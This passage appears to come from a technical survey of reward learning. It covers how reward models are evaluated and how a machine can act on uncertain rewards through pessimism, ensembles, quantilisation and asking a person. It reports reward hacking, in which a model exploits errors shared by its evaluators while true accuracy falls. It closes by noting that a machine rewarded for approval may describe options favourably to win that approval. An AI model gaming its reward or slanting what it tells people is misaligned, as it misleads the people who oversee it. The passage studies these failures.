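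To test connectivity on real data, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

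SHP has the smallest margins, but its high connectivity could explain why it does better than the first two datasets, which focus on safety. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and does best. But four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory variables, and HH-RLHF is no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having higher connectivity and larger margins. UltraFeedback may also do better because the test questions come from it. The table gives the margins of the learned scores, while the theory concerns the margins of the true scores. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

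### What a passed test certifies

A developer can test the estimate on judgements kept out of the training data. An estimate that fails on a share p of cases passes 3,000 independent tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.1%, so after 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

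The certificate holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If optimisation makes some outcomes more frequent, the bound is multiplied by up to the coverage coefficient. It rises from 0.1% to 1.6% for best-of-16 sampling, and with a coefficient of 1,000 it reaches 100% and is uninformative. To avoid this, the developer can test the optimised assistant's answers. The certificate then holds as long as users keep asking the same kinds of question.

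Reusing the tests also weakens them. Suppose a developer tries 50 independent versions of an assistant, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, and releases one that passes all 3,000 tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. To keep 95% confidence across all 50 versions, the developer needs to run about 6,900 tests on each.

A test of this kind puts an upper bound on how often failures happen but not on how bad they are, so it limits the expected loss only if utility is bounded.

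Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no efficient procedure can pass every aligned system and reject every misaligned one when the possible inputs are unlimited. In one example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ is low enough. Any n fixed tests divide the interval from 0 to 1 into gaps, at least one of which is 1/(n + 1) wide or wider. If the limit for alignment falls in the middle of that gap, a tester who never passes a misaligned system must also reject aligned ones over a range of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 0.05 with nine tests.

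Agarwal's proof assumes that the tester fixes the inputs in advance. Nine tests could reduce the rejected range to about 0.001 by repeated halving, and a tester who knew the limit could put a single test there. The wider conclusion depends on the possibility that two systems agree on every test but differ elsewhere, as in Arvan's argument. A statistical certificate is compatible with this conclusion because it allows some chance of error and covers only one distribution.

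### Distances between reward functions

A test set compares two reward functions on particular cases, while a reward distance is meant to measure how differently they would rank policies. The distance must therefore stay the same when either function is shaped or rescaled.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward function with a standard version,

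R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping have the same standard version. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions and sets the distance to √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect match, 0.71 for unrelated functions and 1 for opposites.

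Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that also take account of how the environment works (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). In one member of the family, the standard version is

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the next state that action a really leads to, and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The rescaling and halving are the same as in the distance that Skalse and Abate used to measure the effect of a wrong choice model. On that scale from 0 to 1, unrelated functions are again about 0.71 apart, not 0.5 as they state.

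EPIC and STARC give different distances between the place reward and the button reward from the two-state example. With γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely, the EPIC distance is 0.71. The standard version of the place reward depends only on the next state, and the standard version of the button reward depends only on the current state and the button. EPIC treats the next state as independent of the current state and the button, so the correlation between the two standard versions is zero. The STARC distance is 0 with the original wiring, where both rewards recommend the same buttons. After the buttons are rewired, it is 1, because the two rewards then rank policies in opposite orders.

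The guarantees differ in the same way. Suppose the estimated reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1. For any STARC distance d, the true loss from switching from policy 1 to policy 2 is at most

U × d × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst),

where U is a constant for that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, for at least one such pair of policies. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

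EPIC's bound holds for any transition probabilities, but it is proportional to the overall size of the true reward function, which can be much larger than the difference in return between the best and worst policies. For example, suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for a transition that can't happen, and small rewards of equal size but opposite sign for every other transition. Their EPIC distance is close to zero, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that no bound like STARC's holds for EPIC.

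They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. In a continuous environment, which the theorems don't cover, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimate ranked five hand-written reward functions in the expected order, but it gave a distance of 0.45 (on the halved scale) between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the real distance is 0. An estimate this noisy could not establish that a learned reward is close to the true one.

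*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out another problem with EPIC. The method's first step evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate.

Both distances also need a true reward function to compare with the estimate. Researchers have one in simulations, where *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that EPIC distance from the true reward predicted the performance of trained policies, even in unseen environments. For a real person, the observer needs a trusted substitute, such as a reward model fitted to much more data. By the triangle inequality, the estimate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward, but the observer can't measure that last distance.

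Comparing two estimates can still reveal errors. If two reward models fitted to separate samples of one person's judgements are 0.4 apart, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the truth. If they are close together, sampling noise is probably small, but both could share an error because they assume the same wrong choice model.

### Do benchmarks predict results after optimisation?

Developers mostly evaluate language-model reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers that people or other models have already ranked. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's prompts and answers differ from those in training. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that reward models whose scores vary more are better for training language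 models.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the results of using them. Among eight strong reward models suited to the assistant being trained, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. After reinforcement learning, the assistants all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best assistant. Across the eight, the correlation between benchmark scores and results is about −0.2 for reinforcement learning and about 0.35 for best-of-n. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

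Two other papers found similarly weak links between existing benchmarks and later performance, and much stronger links for the measures they proposed. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained an assistant with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the assistants' results, while accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy on one dataset explained about 13% of the variation in later performance, while a score that also checked the reasons explained about 90%.

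The accuracies in *R-Align* ranged only from 73% to 76%, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The more favourable figures come from the people who designed the new measures, as does the claim in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) that its scores track later performance better than other benchmarks' scores do. Independent tests on new assistants would be more convincing. Still, a benchmark plausibly predicts best when it resembles the intended use, since connectivity and coverage both depend on that resemblance. For a particular assistant, the most direct check is to have people compare the answers it gives before and after optimisation.

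## Acting on an estimate known to be uncertain

Testing rarely finds every error, so a machine usually has to act on an estimate that is still wrong somewhere. It can limit the harm by avoiding options it has little information about, staying close to behaviour people already know, or asking someone.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic rule ranks options by a lower confidence bound, the lowest value each one could plausibly have. Suppose option A has an estimated utility of 5, plus or minus 0.2, and option B has an estimated utility of 7, plus or minus 6. The lower bounds are 4.8 and 1, so the rule picks A. This choice forgoes 2 units of utility if both estimates are right, but avoids a loss of 4 if A is worth 5 and B is worth only 1.

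As the earlier section on optimisation showed, regret comes only from underrating the best option or overrating the chosen one. If every true value lies within its interval, a machine that rates options by their lower bounds never overrates any of them, so its regret is at most the width of the best option's interval. By the same argument, its choice can be worse than any other option by at most the width of that option's interval. The data therefore need to cover only the best option well, or at least one good option. Adding a thousand poorly understood options like B would not weaken this guarantee.

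Pessimism doesn't minimise the largest possible regret. Picking A loses 8.2 if A is worth 4.8 and B is worth 13, while picking B loses at most 4.2, which happens if A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao apply the rule to comparisons with known features. Their algorithm keeps all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data, finds each policy's lowest value under those weights, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. With high probability, its regret shrinks at the same rate as their earlier bound on the error in utility gaps, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's features poorly.

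The details of their four-option case, mentioned earlier, show why plain maximum likelihood fails there. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

| Option | Features | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data contain one comparison between options 2 and 3, and the rest are between options 1 and 2. Option 2 is worse than option 3, but under Bradley–Terry it wins their comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, so the machine picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 unit of utility. More comparisons between options 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the same first feature. The average loss therefore stays above 0.26 however large the sample.

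Under the pessimistic rule, one comparison is only weak evidence about the first weight. With high probability, the rule's set of plausible weights includes the true ones, so option 1's lower bound is no higher than −0.9. Option 4's utility depends only on the second weight. As comparisons between options 1 and 2 accumulate, the estimate of that weight becomes more precise, so option 4's lower bound eventually rises above 0 and the rule picks it, although nobody compared option 4 with anything. This works only because the options share features and utility is linear in them.

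The guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true value, and they can exclude it if the assumed choice model is wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Researchers who use neural networks therefore need a substitute for the interval. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score. The method works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. However, the penalty may also push an unusually good answer's score below that of an ordinary one.

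This loss can be large outside the sampled region. In the running example, the gamble with a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000,010 units had an expected utility between 0.0005 and about 100, so a pessimist takes the certain 10 units, which have a utility of 5. If utility rises by 0.25 per unit, the gamble's expected utility is 25 and the pessimist forgoes 20. Without a limit on how low utility can go, the utility of an unfamiliar outcome may have no finite lower bound.

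### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes down a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it.

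They assume that a designer is more likely to state a reward function if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true one in the training environment. If φ̃ lists the expected totals of each feature when a robot follows the stated reward there, and w is the true weights, then

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at the task. The robot combines this likelihood with a prior over w to get a posterior. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice states. Her choice therefore provides no evidence about the weight on lava, and the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior. One of the two approximations they use amounts to IRL: the robot works out how it would behave in training under the stated reward, then treats this behaviour as β demonstrations from Alice.

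*Inverse Reward Design* points out that uncertainty about the reward doesn't make a robot cautious if it maximises expected reward over the posterior, because this is the same as maximising reward under the posterior's mean. The paper's robot instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case. It can find one worst case for the whole path or a separate one for each step. Using separate worst cases makes the robot more cautious, but it also works with a smaller sample, because no single set of sampled weights has to make every kind of terrain look bad.

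Worst cases also depend on where zero is set. Suppose the posterior is split between weights that make action 1 better than action 2 by 10 and weights that make it worse by 1. If action 2 is set to zero, action 1's worst case is −1 and the robot picks action 2. If action 1 is set to zero, action 2's worst case is −10 and the robot picks action 1. One solution is to set the starting state to zero, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another is to compare each path with the behaviour that the stated reward produced in training.

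Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used grid maps to measure how often a robot's path crossed lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often crossed lava, while the cautious one reliably avoided it when it had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava, but the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

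In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of its terrain type. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Many other linear rewards would have produced the same training behaviour, including some that penalise lava, so the cautious robot still tended to avoid lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only the three familiar terrains, because it could classify lava as the target.

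The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also fails if no reward function in the prior comes close to the true one. For instance, if the features were the colours of the terrain, a weighted sum of red, green and blue might not match Alice's preferences. The experiment used computer-generated stated rewards, so it doesn't show what kinds of mistakes real designers make.

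### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be similar where the data constrain them and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of scores can serve as a rough measure of uncertainty.

Developers can combine the members by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance between them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β:

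adjusted reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r is each member's score. Suppose half the members give option B a score of 1 and half give it 13. With β = 100, the adjusted reward is 6.8, close to the average of 7. With β = 10 it is 5.3, still above A's score of about 5, but with β = 1 it drops to 1.7. The variance penalty is an approximation that works when β is large. It gives 5.2 for β = 10, but −11 for β = 1, far below any member's score.

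None of these rules corrects a mistake that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. With J members and independent parts,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,
expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Suppose each of an ensemble's five members has an error made up of a shared part, c, and an individual part, u. If there is no shared error and Var(u) is 1, disagreement is 0.8 but the average's error has a variance of only 0.2. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.05, disagreement is 0.04 but the error variance is 1.01. Judged by disagreement, the second ensemble seems far more reliable, although its average is far less accurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to determine the shared part from the members' scores alone, because raising an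 answer's true utility by some amount and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

In early experiments with language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models generalised better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately on preferences. But some ways of exploiting the reward still worked because every member made similar errors.

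Using different families of models hasn't solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab tested an ensemble of five evaluators on similar problems. A weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest average score. The pick was correct on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator, chosen in advance, and about 37% for a perfect chooser. The difference between 10.0% and 7.5% is within the margin of error, but the ensemble beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Weighting the evaluators differently did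 not clearly improve the results.

In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. The 1.5 figure may be too low, because the test used another model's scores as the ground truth, and any noise in those scores looks like an error shared by all the evaluators.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A machine can limit the damage from errors it hasn't detected if it starts from a base policy that people consider acceptable, such as imitating a person. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, quantilisation, in 2016. The machine ranks the base policy's possible actions by estimated utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities proportional to the base policy's.

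A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. For any loss that is never negative, the expected loss is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. For example, if the base policy causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is or how the estimate is wrong. Among all rules that make no action more than 1/q times as likely, quantilisation achieves the highest estimated utility on average.

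This safety also limits the gain. If the base policy takes an excellent action once in 10,000 times, the same quantiliser takes it at most once in 100. The guarantee is also useless if the base policy is dangerous or its expected harm is infinite, as it can be when harm has no upper limit.

A long plan can be very unlikely under the base policy even if each of its steps is fairly likely. If a machine quantilises separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, some sequences may become 10¹⁰ times as likely as they are under the base policy. To keep the original bound, it has to quantilise over whole plans, so it needs a good model of which plans the base policy would produce.

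Developers of language models more often subtract from the estimate a penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao argue that such penalties can serve as a form of pessimism, because they keep the policy where there are data. How well this works depends on the penalty. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(estimate/β). If β = 1, an answer whose estimate is 10 higher than another's gets a factor about 22,000 times as large.

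The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1, penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) rises linearly with the estimate, so a difference of 10 in the estimate adds at most 5 to the ratio. Limiting this divergence also limits the error, because the mean error under π is at most C₂ times the root-mean-square error under π₀, where C₂ = √(1 + chi-squared divergence) is the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound.

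A KL penalty provides no such limit when the error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the change with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The root-mean-square error in that example is about 1.7, so keeping the chi-squared divergence below 3 would keep the mean error below 3.5. This guarantee would also fail if the tail were heavy enough to make the root-mean-square error infinite.

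The stricter penalty also makes rare good answers harder to reach. If the base model gives a perfect answer once in 400 attempts, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 6 but a chi-squared divergence of 399.

### Asking a person

A cautious machine gives up good options that a person could have identified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to fixing badly specified rewards.

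To see how much a question can help, suppose B in the first example is equally likely to be worth 1 or 13, and A is worth 5. Without asking, a machine that picks B gets 7 on average, and a pessimistic one picks A and gets 5. If a person can say which value of B is right, the machine takes B when it is worth 13 and A otherwise, for an average of 9. Asking is therefore better than picking B outright if the act of asking reduces the value obtained by less than 2.

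The machine must first detect when to ask. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, measured how well ensemble disagreement does this. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset to predict the probability that one answer beats another. A language model judged which answer was better. On new comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the judge 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its models disagreed least, but only 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. A randomly chosen mistake had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct verdict about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

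Disagreement within the ensemble is too weak a signal to rely on alone. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons. If a person had reviewed the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement and corrected every mistake, the error rate would have fallen only to about 20.2%, leaving five of every six mistakes in place.

Formenti and colleagues therefore look for doubtful cases in advance. They set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds:

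1. The leader, a language model, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The follower, another language model, reads it and writes an alternative.
3. Training rewards the follower when the ensemble disagrees about which answer is better, and rewards the leader when it agrees.

The comparisons that cause the most disagreement are then candidates for human labels. The leader tries to make the follower's job harder, so that the follower can't rely on weaknesses in one fixed style of answer. Penalties keep both players close to their original behaviour. Formenti and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of prompts and answers, the game with these penalties has a single equilibrium and their basic algorithm converges to it, but there is no such proof for the language model version.

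Formenti and colleagues set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained players' comparisons exceeded. After training, 33.7% exceeded it. The share of comparisons that both exceeded the threshold and reversed the judge's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But reversals overall fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the game made mistakes easier to find without producing more of them. It can't reliably find mistakes that all five models share, since those cause little disagreement. They also haven't tested whether correcting the mistakes makes the ensemble more reliable.

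Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms if serious cases were rare. If one case in a million is dangerous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the person will see about 10,000 harmless cases for each dangerous one and may start approving cases without checking them. The machine also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is easier for a robot that can stand still than for a car on a motorway.

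Asking helps only if the person can judge the unfamiliar case better than the machine. If they misjudge B's value 20% of the time, the machine's average in the example falls from 9 to 7.8, and a question that subtracts 0.5 from that average is barely worth asking. At an error rate of 30%, the average is 7.2, and the machine would do better to pick B without asking. Asking again doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

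The person's answer also depends on what they know about the options. A machine that describes B and earns reward when the person approves of it may learn to describe B favourably. The person's approval is then weak evidence that they would want B if they understood it.
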